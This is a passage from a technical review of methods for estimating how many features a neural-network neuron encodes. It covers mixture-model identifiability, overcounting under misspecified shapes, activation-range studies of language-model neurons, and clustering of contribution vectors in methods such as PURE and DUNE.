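Teicher's theorem covers only finite mixtures. With infinitely many components, uniqueness can fail even for normal distributions. For example, a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 is also an infinite mixture of normal distributions with standard deviation 0.8, whose means are normally distributed with standard deviation 0.6, since the variances 0.64 and 0.36 add up to 1. *Identifiability of infinite location-scale Gaussian mixtures* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) starts from this property of normal noise, which also makes an unknown σ troublesome.

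A single hump in a neuron's activation distribution could come from pure noise with σ = 1, or from noise with σ = 0.8 plus a very large number of weak features. The linear independence condition allows both explanations because, as *Identifiable Markov Switching Models with Instantaneous Effects and Exponential Families* (2026) points out, it only rules out expressing one component in terms of finitely many others.

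A mixture of finitely many components can still be very close to a single normal distribution. When the three components described earlier have means 1.04 apart and standard deviations of 0.8, it takes about 110,000 inputs to distinguish their mixture from a standard normal.

If the variance is fixed and known, the ambiguity disappears, even with infinitely many components. The characteristic function of the noise is never zero, so dividing it out recovers the distribution of the means, as in the Fourier method described earlier. An independent measurement of σ would therefore resolve the ambiguity that remains when only the activation distribution is known.

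When both means and variances can vary, whether an infinite mixture is unique depends on which combinations are allowed. Nguyen and Nguyen prove that it is unique if the mean is a continuous function of the variance over a bounded range. Uniqueness can fail if the variance is a function of the mean, even if that function is smooth, and this case is closer to a neuron whose clusters get wider at higher activations. They also show that allowing a single additional combination of mean and variance can make an identifiable model unidentifiable.

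### What happens when the component shape is wrong

In practice, researchers assume that the components are normal, and this assumption is usually at least slightly wrong. Cai and colleagues prove that, in a Bayesian estimate of k, even a slight error makes the posterior probability of every finite k tend to zero as the number of inputs grows. The posterior keeps moving to higher numbers instead of settling on one that is somewhat too high.

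The theorem has three main conditions:

- The true distribution is not a finite mixture of the assumed components.
- The prior gives some probability to finite mixtures arbitrarily close to the true distribution.
- The component family is well behaved. Similar parameters give similar distributions, finite mixtures are identifiable, and a component whose parameters run off to extremes becomes either very flat or very concentrated.

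Normal distributions with unknown means and variances satisfy the third condition. The second condition is also mild, because mixtures of normal distributions can approximate almost any smooth density.

As the amount of data grows, the posterior concentrates on mixtures that are close to the true distribution. But for any fixed k, mixtures with at most k components can't get arbitrarily close. If a sequence of them did, its parameters would either converge or go to extreme values. If they converged, the limit would be a mixture of at most k components that equals the true distribution, which the first condition rules out. If they went to extreme values, some of the probability would either spread out until its density vanished or concentrate at a single point, and neither is possible when the true distribution has an ordinary density. So for every k, the posterior probability of k or fewer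 components approaches zero.

A Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal one. If the data come from a single Laplace distribution, the log-likelihood of the best-fitting normal is lower than the Laplace's by an average of 0.072 per input, or 72 for 1,000 inputs. Under BIC, a second normal component with its own variance is worth adding if it recovers just 10.4 of that. This shortfall grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the BIC penalty grows only with its logarithm, so in larger samples smaller errors of shape justify another component. With a billion inputs and components that share a common variance, an improvement of 0.00000002 per input is enough to justify adding one.

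Cai and colleagues tested the prediction on simulated samples of 50 to 10,000 observations. The posterior settled on the right number of components when the data came from one or two normal components, but with one or two Laplace components it moved to higher numbers as the sample grew. This happened even when 99 percent of the data came from a mixture of two normal components and only 1 percent from a Laplace distribution.

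They then fitted normal mixtures to increasingly large subsets of two gene-expression datasets for which the number of groups was known. One had 3,008 cells from mouse brains, with 558 measurements per cell, and the other had 203 samples of human lung tissue, with 1,543 measurements each. For the mouse data, the posterior gave the right number of groups with 100 cells, but too many as they added more. The lung data showed the same pattern. At each of the larger sample sizes, the posterior was concentrated on a few values of k, so a researcher who looked at only one of those sizes would have had no sign that the answer was wrong.

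Setting a maximum for k doesn't help. Cai and colleagues show that the posterior then typically concentrates on that maximum, so the estimate is just the maximum the researcher chose. More flexible components don't help either, unless their shape is exactly right.

Non-Bayesian methods have similar trouble. In *Structurally Aware Robust Model Selection for Mixtures*, Li and Huggins (2024) fitted normal mixtures to 10,000 observations from two skewed components, and BIC selected more than two components. In *Semiparametric robust mixture of experts based on nonparametric maximum likelihood* (2026), which used simulated samples of only 200 observations, a model with normal errors tended to have too many components when the true errors weren't normal, particularly when the data were contaminated.

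If a neuron's features are graded, their contributions aren't normal and the theorem applies, so the estimated k grows with the number of inputs. If the features are all on-off and the noise is exactly normal, the model is correct and the posterior converges to the true k. But the true k for 20 independent features can exceed a million, so a correct estimate would be no more useful as a count of features than one that keeps growing.

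The theorem describes the limit of infinite data. Cai and colleagues allow that the posterior may still be useful for a particular sample if the researcher accounts for how the answer depends on sample size. A simple check is to repeat the estimate on subsets of the recorded activations of increasing size. If k keeps rising, the fit may be adding components to correct for a mismatch between the assumed and actual component shapes, although rare features that appear only in larger samples would also raise k.

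### Dirichlet process mixtures overcount even with the right shape

Dirichlet process mixtures, which Gupta and Kumar used on neurons, also have a problem that doesn't depend on misspecification. In *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency*, Miller and Harrison (2013) consider data from a single standard normal distribution and a model that assumes normal components with the correct variance. As the sample size grows, the posterior probability that the data form one cluster goes to zero.

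The main cause is how the prior divides the data among clusters, rather than the increase in the expected number of clusters as n grows. With a concentration parameter of 1, the prior probability that all n observations form one cluster is 1/n. The prior probability that one observation forms its own cluster and the rest form another is 1/(n − 1), because there are n ways to choose the single observation, each with probability 1/[n(n − 1)]. The two outcomes are therefore about equally likely under the prior.

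Moving one typical observation into its own cluster lowers the likelihood by a factor that doesn't grow with the number of observations, n, so the posterior can't rule out such splits. Larger splits also contribute, with clusters of one, two, three or more observations adding probability in proportion to 1, ½, ⅓ and so on. The sum of these contributions grows without limit as n increases, so two clusters eventually become far more probable than one.

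*Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* (Miller and Harrison, 2013) extends the result to mixtures with any number of components and to many component families, including normal distributions with unknown means and covariances. It proves that the posterior doesn't concentrate on the true number of components in these cases, though the probability of that number need not go to zero. In simulations with four components, the model typically found the four large clusters and a few tiny extra ones. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) extends the theorem to other Bayesian mixtures.

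Miller and Harrison describe the problem as misapplying a model that suits density estimation. Researchers often delete the tiny clusters before counting, but in 2013 nobody had shown that this gives a consistent estimate. Deleting them is also risky when studying a neuron, because a rare feature would produce a tiny cluster. Miller and Harrison recommend a prior on k instead, but they expected misspecification to badly affect its estimates, and Cai and colleagues later proved that it does.

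Maximum likelihood without a penalty has a similar weakness. Wilcox (2012) studied data from a single normal distribution, fitted with a mixture of any number of normal components that have the correct variance. As the sample grows, the probability that the fit has more than one component tends to 1.

### Allowing for a wrong shape

Several methods try to keep the estimate stable by allowing small discrepancies between the model and the data. *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening* (Miller and Dunson, 2015) replaces the usual posterior, which conditions on the exact observed data, with a coarsened posterior, which conditions on data from the model being close to the observed data. If closeness is measured by relative entropy and the allowed distance has an exponential prior with mean 1/α, this is approximately equivalent to raising the likelihood to the power α/(α + n).

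The effective sample size is then αn/(α + n), which never exceeds α. With α = 1,250, 10,000 inputs count as about 1,111, and a billion count as about 1,250. However large n gets, there is therefore never enough evidence to justify components that correct for small errors of shape. When Miller and Dunson applied the method to data from two skewed components, the usual posterior moved to higher k as n grew, while the coarsened one stabilised at two.

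The researcher must choose α, which means deciding in advance how wrong the model is. That choice also limits which features the method can find. With σ known, a feature active on 1 percent of inputs, at a separation of 2σ, takes about 8,700 inputs to detect. With α = 1,250, no amount of data would provide that much evidence, so the method would treat the feature as an error of shape. The choice of distance also matters, as *Coarsened mixtures of hierarchical skew normal kernels for flow cytometry analyses* (2020) notes, because it determines which kinds of deviation the method tolerates.

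Li and Huggins object that a tolerance for the whole distribution doesn't guarantee a meaningful number of components. In their simulations, the coarsened posterior split a strongly skewed component when the other component was less skewed. They apply the tolerance to each component instead:

1. Fit a mixture for each k up to some maximum.
2. Assign each observation to a component at random, using the probabilities from the fit.
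3. Measure the discrepancy between each component's assumed shape and the observations assigned to it.
4. Subtract a tolerance ρ from each discrepancy, replace negative results with zero, and multiply by the number of observations in the component.
5. Add these numbers together, add a penalty proportional to k, and choose the k with the lowest total.

Li and Huggins prove that this method finds the true number of components, k, in large samples, under assumptions about the tolerance ρ. With k components, each one must fit to within ρ. With fewer, the overall fit must be clearly worse than ρ allows. Rare features make the second assumption hard to meet. Dropping a feature that is active on 1 percent of inputs changes the probability of any range of activations by at most 0.01, so a tolerance loose enough to accept skewed clusters may also accept a model that lacks the feature. *Robust Model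 Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* (2026) extends this approach beyond mixtures and also requires a bound on how badly the worst component fits.

Another option is to give less weight to observations that fit the model badly, as in *Robustifying likelihoods by optimistically re-weighting data* (2023). On 1,000 observations from one normal and one non-normal component, AIC and BIC selected too many components, while the reweighted versions selected two. But the method assumes that the observations it downweights are contamination, and for a neuron they could be the only evidence of a rare feature.

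*Robust model selection using likelihood as data* (2026) estimates how well the best mixture of k components approximates the data, for each k. This has a definite answer even if no mixture is correct. A researcher could use it to say that four components describe a neuron's activations almost as well as ten, but this would not establish that four components generated the data.

### Merging components

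Another response is to accept that the fit uses too many normal components and group them afterwards. Two narrow components that together form one skewed cluster would count as one. Cai and colleagues list several models of this kind, in which each component is itself a mixture, and note that nobody had worked out how these models' estimates of k behave as the amount of data grows.

Merging components requires a rule for which ones belong together, and the density doesn't determine that rule. *Identifiability of Nonparametric Mixture Models and Bayes Optimal Clustering* gives an example in which three different groupings of the same normal components are equally valid as mixtures of two broader components. A rule might merge components that overlap heavily, but that assumes separate groups don't overlap, and two features with similar weights on a neuron would overlap.

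Grouping clusters also can't separate independent features when they are active together. In the neuron with weights 1 and 2, the cluster at level 3 contains the inputs on which both features are active, so it belongs to both. No way of assigning each cluster to exactly one group recovers the two features.

### Recording several neurons together

The joint activations of several neurons contain information that no analysis of a single neuron can extract. In *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (2008), Allman, Matias and Rhodes study mixtures in which each observation consists of several measurements. They show that mixtures of on-off measurements are generically identifiable (identifiable for all but an exceptional set of parameter values) when the number of components is known and there are enough measurements. They also cover measurements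 whose distributions have no assumed shape, so joint data can replace the assumption about shape that is needed when working from one neuron's histogram.

This requires conditional independence, meaning that the measurements vary independently of each other within each component. Neurons in a layer with superposition are unlikely to meet this requirement. A weak feature that adds to the spread of a cluster on one neuron usually affects other neurons too, so their values remain correlated within the cluster.

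*A Cramér–Wold theorem for mixtures* (Fraiman, Moreno and Ransford, 2024) avoids that assumption for normal components. It proves that projections onto a fixed, finite set of lines are enough to tell two normal mixtures apart. The number of lines depends only on the dimension and the total number of components in the two mixtures. A researcher could therefore identify a layer's mixture from separate histograms along enough well-chosen directions, provided the components are exactly normal and their maximum number is known.

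Joint recordings can also help with the step from k to M. On one neuron, the two-feature and three-feature explanations can't be distinguished because 3 = 1 + 2. Across the whole layer, two additive features with directions w₁ and w₂ put their joint cluster exactly at w₁ + w₂, so a cluster anywhere else rules out the two-feature explanation. An unrelated third feature could match the sum on one neuron by chance, but it would be very unlikely to match it on every neuron. A cluster at w₁ + w₂ still doesn't rule out a third feature, because one with that direction would produce the same activations on every neuron in the layer.

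## Activation ranges of labelled concepts in language-model neurons

Given inputs labelled by subject, a researcher can plot a separate histogram of a neuron's activations for each subject. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) did this for several language models in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*. They found that the activations for each subject form a roughly bell-shaped curve, and that on some neurons these curves have clearly different centres. If most neurons worked this way, each subject would supply one component of the activation distribution, and the number of components k would equal the number of subjects.

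### Recording activations by class

Haider and colleagues use the labels of five text-classification datasets as concepts. IMDB and SST2 contain positive and negative film reviews. AG-News has four classes of news story (world, sports, business, and science and technology), Emotions has six emotion labels, and DBPedia-14 has 14 classes of encyclopedia entry.

Haider and colleagues studied BERT, DistilBERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B. The first three were fine-tuned on the classification tasks, while Llama classified texts using a few examples in its prompt. For each text, they recorded one activation vector, usually from the penultimate layer. For GPT-2 and Llama, they recorded it just before the model writes the label. For Llama, they kept only texts that the model classified correctly, 2,000 per class.

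These choices make the classes easier to separate. A model's activations must differ when it is about to write "sports" rather than "business", whether or not any neuron encodes sport as a subject. Leaving out misclassified texts also removes the cases most likely to fall between two classes.

The recorded values are coordinates of the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. This vector has no privileged basis, so each coordinate may correspond to an arbitrary direction.

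Haider and colleagues ranked neurons by their average absolute activation on a concept's texts to find those that matter most for that concept. They call the top-ranked neurons salient, and a neuron polysemantic if it is salient for more than one concept. In GPT-2, the top 30 percent of neurons for positive and for negative IMDB reviews overlap by more than 60 percent, compared with 30 percent for two random selections.

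This definition also includes neurons that have a large value on every input. Two GPT-2 neurons were in the top 5 percent for all four AG-News classes. The class curves are partly separate for neuron 480 but coincide completely for neuron 675, so neuron 675's value carries almost no information about the class.

### How normal the curves are

For each neuron and class, Haider and colleagues measured the skewness and kurtosis of the activations, along with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. This statistic is the largest gap between the cumulative curve of the activations and that of a normal distribution with the same mean and variance. They counted a neuron as practically normal if the gap was at most 0.1. The table gives averages over neurons, and its kurtosis values are on a scale where a normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3.

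| Dataset | Kurtosis, Llama | Practically normal, Llama | Kurtosis, GPT-2 | Practically normal, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.93 | 99.95% | 3.66 | 100.00% |
| SST2 | 3.59 | 99.93% | 3.20 | 100.00% |
| AG-News | 3.41 | 99.95% | 3.21 | 99.18% |
| Emotions | 3.16 | 99.88% | 3.02 | 94.46% |
| DBPedia-14 | 3.99 | 91.33% | 3.94 | 97.82% |

Average skewness was within 0.01 of zero in every case. This is weak evidence of symmetry, because left-skewed and right-skewed neurons cancel out in an average.

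The tolerance of 0.1 is also loose enough to miss a class whose activations form two clusters. Two equally common normal clusters 3σ apart have two visible peaks but differ from a single normal distribution by only 0.06. At 4σ the difference is 0.099, still just within the tolerance. Haider and colleagues argue that their statistics would reveal a class whose activations formed separate clusters. Kurtosis is better evidence for this, since the 3σ pair would have a kurtosis of about 2.0. Averages above 3 make it unlikely that most neurons split a class into two equal clusters, although a minority could.

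A class with a near-normal curve could still contain many features, because a sum of many small features has the same shape. Suppose the excess kurtosis within a class comes entirely from independent, equally weighted on-off features that each fire on 1 percent of texts. Llama's highest average kurtosis, for DBPedia-14, would then imply about 96 features, and its lowest, for Emotions, about 590. If each feature fired on 0.1 percent of texts, the figures would be about 1,000 and 6,200. The real firing rates are unknown, so these figures illustrate how many features one smooth curve could contain and are not estimates for any real neuron.

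Many small features can also give two classes different centres, as in the earlier example of prose and code, even if no single feature reliably distinguishes the classes.

Measurements from different layers of GPT-2 support this reading. On AG-News, 95 percent of neurons in the second layer have practically normal activations, as do 97 percent or more from the third layer on. But the class curves overlap heavily in the early layers and start to separate only around layers 5 and 6. The bell shape therefore appears whether or not the neuron distinguishes the classes. Haider and colleagues note that *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, a 2024 study of recurring neuron types, also found activations that look roughly normal.

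### How far apart the classes are

Haider and colleagues describe the overlap between concepts as minimal in their abstract and as limited elsewhere. Their plots of six Llama neurons on AG-News show limited overlap for the two top-ranked neurons, more for the two middle-ranked ones, and the most for the two bottom-ranked ones.

They also use the AUROC to measure the overlap between every pair of classes within each dataset. The AUROC is the probability that a random activation from one class is higher than a random activation from the other, so it is 0.5 when the two distributions are the same and 1 when they are completely separate. The table gives the share of pairs at each level of overlap.

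| Model and dataset | Under 25% | 25–50% | 50–75% | Over 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, DBPedia-14 | 85.9 | 6.2 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| BERT, Emotions | 56.1 | 17.9 | 14.2 | 11.8 |
| BERT, AG-News | 52.3 | 20.0 | 14.8 | 12.9 |
| GPT-2, DBPedia-14 | 66.7 | 13.5 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
| GPT-2, Emotions | 22.0 | 25.7 | 26.5 | 25.9 |
| GPT-2, AG-News | 22.9 | 27.0 | 25.7 | 24.4 |
| Llama, DBPedia-14 | 26.8 | 25.4 | 24.2 | 23.7 |
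| Llama, Emotions | 4.4 | 19.7 | 34.1 | 41.7 |
| Llama, AG-News | 17.9 | 26.5 | 27.5 | 28.1 |

"Minimal overlap" fairly describes BERT on DBPedia-14 but not Llama on Emotions, where three quarters of the pairs overlap by more than half. Pooling the classes from all the datasets raises the share of Llama pairs with less than 25 percent overlap to 43 percent. Many of those pairs come from different classification tasks, which could account for some of the separation.

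Haider and colleagues don't state how they turn an AUROC into a percentage of overlap, which leaves two natural readings. The percentage could be the area that the two curves share, or it could be twice the difference between 1 and the AUROC. For normal curves with the same σ, both readings convert to a separation:

| Overlap | Separation if it is the shared area | Separation if it is 2(1 − AUROC) |
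|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.3σ | 1.6σ |
| 50% | 1.3σ | 1.0σ |
| 75% | 0.6σ | 0.5σ |

On either reading, about half of the Llama pairs on DBPedia-14, 56 percent on AG-News and 76 percent on Emotions are less than 1.4σ apart. Two equally common classes form two peaks only if their centres are more than 2σ apart, so at most a quarter of the Emotions pairs could do so, and probably far fewer. A method that counts peaks without using the labels would miss most of these classes. For example, four equally common classes with centres spaced 1σ apart form a single peak.

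### The range rule and the erasure experiments

In their method, NeuronLens, Haider and colleagues calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each class's activations and assign the class the range from μ − τσ to μ + τσ. They set τ to 2.5, so the range would cover 98.8 percent of a normal distribution.

The researchers test whether a range matters to the model by trying to erase a concept. They take the neurons most salient for it (half of all neurons in BERT and GPT-2, 30 percent in Llama) and set each one to zero whenever its value falls inside the concept's range. They compare this with setting the same neurons to zero on every input. Ideally, the model would fail on the target concept and work normally on the others. The table shows the fall in accuracy, in percentage points.

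| Model and dataset | Target, whole neurons | Target, range only | Other concepts, whole neurons | Other concepts, range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, AG-News | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, Emotions | 73.5 | 73.7 | 10.3 | 4.4 |
| GPT-2, DBPedia-14 | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama, AG-News | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama, Emotions | 79.5 | 79.7 | 69.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama, DBPedia-14 | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

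Erasing only the range harms the target concept almost as much as erasing whole neurons, and it does less harm to the other concepts. The one exception is on AG-News, where GPT-2's average confidence in the other concepts falls by 0.22 with the range method and by 0.16 with whole-neuron erasure. With either method, BERT's accuracy on the target falls by only 29 points at most, and its accuracy on other concepts doesn't fall.

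The range method also preserves more of Llama's general ability than setting whole neurons to zero. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rises from 7.0 in the unmodified model to about 8 with the range method and to between 11.6 and 12.8 with whole-neuron zeroing. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, stay near the original 0.53 with the range method and fall by up to 0.02 with whole-neuron zeroing.

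Even so, erasing a single class from Llama with the range method lowers the other classes' scores by 48 to 66 points, because the ranges overlap. Each range is 5σ wide, so two ranges are disjoint only if the class centres are at least 5σ apart. When the centres are 2.3σ apart, 58 percent of the other class's activations fall inside the target's range, and at 1.3σ about 88 percent do.

Any range would give some of the benefit, since setting a neuron to zero on only some inputs does less harm than doing so on all of them. A better comparison would use another range that contains as many activations but isn't centred on the concept. Results from a gentler intervention support the same explanation. Haider and colleagues scaled activations down according to their distance from the class mean, to zero at the mean and to half their value at the edges of the range. On DBPedia-14, Llama then lost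 11 to 31 points on the other classes, but it lost only 24 points on one target class.

They also varied τ in GPT-2 on AG-News. Accuracy on the target class fell from 0.90 at τ = 0.3 to 0.61 at τ = 2.4, then levelled off. Accuracy on the other classes fell from 0.93 at τ = 2.4 to 0.88 at τ = 4.5. This supports setting τ to 2.5 in the rule, but accuracy on the target would also level off for a class made of many features, as long as the distribution of its activations has one peak.

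Haider and colleagues applied the same test to sparse autoencoder latents in Gemma-2-2B. With the larger of two dictionaries, the range method reduced the loss on other classes from 17.5 to 9.8 points and the rise in perplexity from 6.2 to 0.3. They conclude that latents aren't strictly monosemantic. But this test also lacks a comparison with other ranges, which matters because setting a latent for one graded feature to zero only at certain strengths would also do less damage.

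### The labels set the count

NeuronLens can't estimate how many features a neuron encodes, because it produces one range per label. Each additional label would add another range without any change in the network. The same Llama neuron gets two ranges from IMDB, four from AG-News, six from Emotions and 14 from DBPedia-14. Haider and colleagues also tested much narrower concepts, such as individual pronouns, opening brackets and verb forms. Erasing Llama's range for "they" lowered accuracy on that word by 61 points and on other pronouns by 9. Erasing whole neurons lowered accuracy by 50 and 40 points, respectively.

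A broad class may contain many features. Haider and colleagues examined texts from across the range of neuron 1525, which they associate with science and technology. Texts near the mean are about computer chips, those at the upper edge are about subscription plans and phone suppliers, and the lower edge includes a story about genetically altered mice that could run for hours. The neuron's value therefore varies with the subject within the class, as it would if several features contributed to it. This evidence is only suggestive, because a language model assigned the themes with access to both the class labels and each text's position in the range.

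*From Directions to Regions* (2026) finds similar structure in whole activation vectors. It fits mixtures of normal components to the residual streams of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, without using class labels. Several neighbouring components together cover emotions, but individual ones are specific to happiness or surprise. In fits with more components, a larger share of the components are narrow. The number of emotion components therefore depends partly on how many components the researcher allows.

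Labels can also be too narrow. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* compares how single neurons respond to seven languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, 58 percent of the neurons associated with Chinese respond similarly to Japanese and differently to the other five languages. Counting one concept per label would count Chinese and Japanese as two concepts for these neurons, although their activations give little evidence that they distinguish the two languages.

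### Separations between languages

The language study comes closest to an independent replication, though it uses different labels and different neurons. It records neurons in the feed-forward layers after the activation function, using samples of 100,000 words or word pieces per language. It selects the 1 percent of neurons that best separate some languages from the rest.

For the selected neurons that distinguish one language from the rest, the average gap between that language's mean and the mean for the others is 1.4 to 2.2 times the neuron's standard deviation, depending on the model and language. If that standard deviation covers all seven languages, and the other six share one distribution, the gap is about 1.6σ to 3.3σ, where σ is the standard deviation within a language. A language that makes up a seventh of the sample forms its own peak only above about 3.2σ, so even in this selected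 group, the average neuron would have one peak or barely two if the languages were mixed without labels. The conversion is rough because the activation function distorts the clusters.

In *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification*, replacing the selected neurons' values with their averages for other languages raised Llama's prediction error in the target language by 1.198. A control that moved randomly chosen neurons by the same number of standard deviations raised it by only 0.013. This is good evidence that the separations between languages affect the model's predictions. The paper also reports that 63 to 72 percent of the neurons specific to English have a negative average on English text, so a method that uses only positive activations would miss them.

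### Distributions without labels

A counting method has to work with the pooled distribution, in which inputs are not sorted by concept. *Accelerating Large Language Models through Partially Linear Feed-Forward Network* (2025) measured such distributions just before the activation function in several models, including Falcon-7B and LLaMA2-7B. About 65 percent of each neuron's values fall within 18 to 20 percent of its total range. A normal distribution would give about the same result, although the paper treats this as a strong concentration. The central 65 percent of a normal distribution spans 1.9σ, and the total range is about 9σ to 10σ in a sample of between a few hundred thousand and a few million values. The measurement is therefore compatible with a single smooth peak and gives no sign of separate clusters.

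Other neurons have values that are clearly not normally distributed. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes one such neuron in a small model whose training left most of its weights at zero. Before the activation function, the neuron's values have a mean of −2.0, a standard deviation of 1.1 and a strong skew. The highest values, between 3.5 and 3.9, come mostly from verbs of speech such as "whispered" and "announced". The lowest, between −7.2 and −6.4, come mostly from "is" and "are". The highest values are at least five standard deviations above the mean, where a normal distribution would put about one value in 3.5 million.

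Looking only at the top of that distribution would suggest that the neuron responds to speech verbs and would miss the words at the other end. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that this is a general problem, because the highest activations account for only a very small part of a neuron's causal effect and the inputs behind lower activations are often very different.

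The concepts a neuron encodes do not necessarily have separate activation ranges. *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues, 2025) discusses the finding of separate ranges but proposes instead that a neuron combines categories from the previous layer, and that its most important activations occur where those categories intersect. The additive model also allows this, because a neuron's activation can be highest on inputs where two features are active together.

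## Counting concepts by clustering the inputs that activate a neuron

When two unrelated concepts give a neuron the same value, that value alone cannot distinguish them. But different concepts often activate the neuron through different neurons in the previous layer. Several methods therefore collect the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, record which upstream neurons produced each activation, group the inputs by those upstream neurons, and count the groups.

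### Where an activation comes from

Before its activation function, a neuron's value is

z = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + b

where qⱼ is the value of upstream neuron j, wⱼ is the weight on its connection, and b is a constant. The product wⱼqⱼ is the contribution of upstream neuron j, and the list of all these products is the contribution vector. Its entries add up to z, apart from the constant.

Suppose a neuron has three upstream neurons and b = 0, and responds to pictures of dogs and of cars:

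| Picture | Contribution 1 | Contribution 2 | Contribution 3 | Neuron's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First dog | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| Second dog | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| First car | 0.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Second car | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 3.0 |

All four values are equal, so a histogram shows a single cluster, but the contribution vectors form two clusters, one for the dogs and one for the cars. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. It is 0.99 between the two dogs and between the two cars, but only 0.2 to 0.4 between a dog and a car.

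Comparing directions also handles graded features. A fainter dog with contributions 1.0, 0.5 and 0.0 gives the neuron a value of 1.5, but its contribution vector points in the same direction as the first dog's. If the previous layer fits the additive model, each feature adds its value times a fixed vector, so a graded feature's contribution vectors all lie on one ray when it is active alone, even though it spreads out the neuron's activation distribution. Directions also distinguish features with equal weights. In the pentagon network, B and E share a cluster on neuron 1, but they enter the network through different inputs, so their contribution vectors are perpendicular.

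The number of clusters can still differ from the number of features. If a picture contains both a dog and a car, and their contributions add, the vector is (2, 2, 2). Its similarity to each of the first dog and the first car is 0.77, so such pictures form a third cluster. The neuron's activation on them is 6, twice its activation on either object alone. A method that keeps only the inputs with the highest activations could therefore find only this joint cluster and count one concept.

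Features that don't affect the neuron's value can also create clusters. Suppose an outdoor background contributes +3 through a fourth upstream neuron and −3 through a fifth. These cancel, so the neuron's value is still 3 for any dog or car. But the similarity between an outdoor dog and an outdoor car is now 0.83, while that between an outdoor dog and an indoor dog is 0.47. A clustering algorithm could easily find three groups (indoor dogs, indoor cars, and anything outdoors) even though the neuron responds to only two features.

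### PURE and neuron embeddings

In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) split neurons in the penultimate layer of three ResNet image classifiers. For each neuron, they took the 100 ImageNet pictures that activated it most and multiplied each upstream neuron's value by the gradient, the rate at which the studied neuron's value changes with the upstream one. If a single linear step connects the two layers and the studied neuron's ReLU is on, the gradient equals the weight, and these products form the contribution vector above.

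They then grouped the 100 vectors with k-means. This algorithm places k centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Each centre becomes a "virtual neuron", and a new picture belongs to the nearest one. For example, they split the lipstick-and-boar neuron this way.

The researcher chooses k, the number of groups, so PURE doesn't estimate the number of concepts. Dreyer and colleagues mostly used two. To check the groups, they cropped each picture to the part that mattered for the neuron's activation and compared the crops using CLIP, a model that places images and text in a shared space. By this measure, for every k from two to five, PURE separated the pictures better than clustering the activations of the neuron's whole layer did.

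They offer only indirect evidence of how many concepts a neuron encodes. They split the CLIP representations of each neuron's pictures into two groups. For a few hundred of ResNet-50's 2,048 neurons, this greatly increased similarity within the groups, which suggests that those neurons are more polysemantic than the rest. As the number of groups, k, rose, the distance between groups often fell, which they take as a sign that most neurons have roughly one meaning. But two was clearly the wrong number of groups for some neurons, including neuron 1177, which seemed to have three.

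Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, applied the same idea to the language model GPT-2 small, with a method that doesn't fix the number of groups:

1. Run 10,000 web texts through the model. For each neuron, keep the first 100 examples that reach at least 75 percent of its highest known activation.
2. Multiply the vector that enters the neuron's layer by the neuron's weights, entry by entry. This "neuron embedding" is again a contribution vector.
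3. Calculate the distance between every two embeddings as 1 minus their cosine similarity.
4. Start with every example as its own cluster, and keep merging the closest clusters until the remaining ones are more than 0.5 apart.

One neuron in the seventh layer had six clusters. Two of them concerned numbers of events and were close together in the hierarchy of merges, so a somewhat looser threshold would presumably have given five. Another neuron had a common behaviour and a rare one, in a ratio of almost 50 to 1. About 14 percent of samples of 100 examples would contain no instance of the rare behaviour.

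Foote gives no average number of clusters per neuron. As evidence that the clusters are meaningful, Foote gives examples and compares the method with clustering the incoming vectors without multiplying them by the weights. Including the weights lowered the typical distance within clusters from 0.31 to 0.21 and raised the distance between clusters from 0.63 to 0.73. So the weights help filter out information the neuron ignores, although tighter clusters are not necessarily correct.

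### DUNE

Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, go a step further and rebuild the network with each neuron replaced by several subunits, one per cluster. Their main experiments use DINOv2, a vision model that divides a picture into patches and computes an activation vector for each. They kept two randomly chosen vectors per ImageNet picture. The method then works as follows:

1. Collect the vectors on which the neuron is most active, typically 400,000 of them.
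2. Calculate the contribution vector for each, and scale it to length 1 so that only its direction counts.
3. Group the contribution vectors with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for densely packed regions and leaves ambiguous points out of every cluster. It determines the number of clusters itself, but the researcher sets the smallest size that a cluster may have.
4. Average the vectors in each cluster to find which upstream neurons matter most to it.
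5. Create one subunit per cluster. If an upstream neuron clearly matters more to some clusters than to others, give its weight to their subunits. Otherwise, divide the weight equally among all subunits.

The subunits' weights add up to the neuron's original weights, so the subunits' values add up to exactly the neuron's original value and the network behaves as before.

With the usual settings, DUNE found an average of eight clusters per neuron in DINOv2's last layer. To check these clusters, Bağcı and colleagues measured the similarity between the network's representations of each subunit's top 100 pictures. On this coherence score, where 100 means identical, the original neurons scored 36 and the subunits scored 65. They also tested how well a single concept could predict a subunit's activation on new pictures. The average correlation was 0.10 for the original neurons and 0.34 for the subunits.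 A correlation of 0.34 explains only about 12 percent of the variance, so one concept still falls far short of fully describing a typical subunit.

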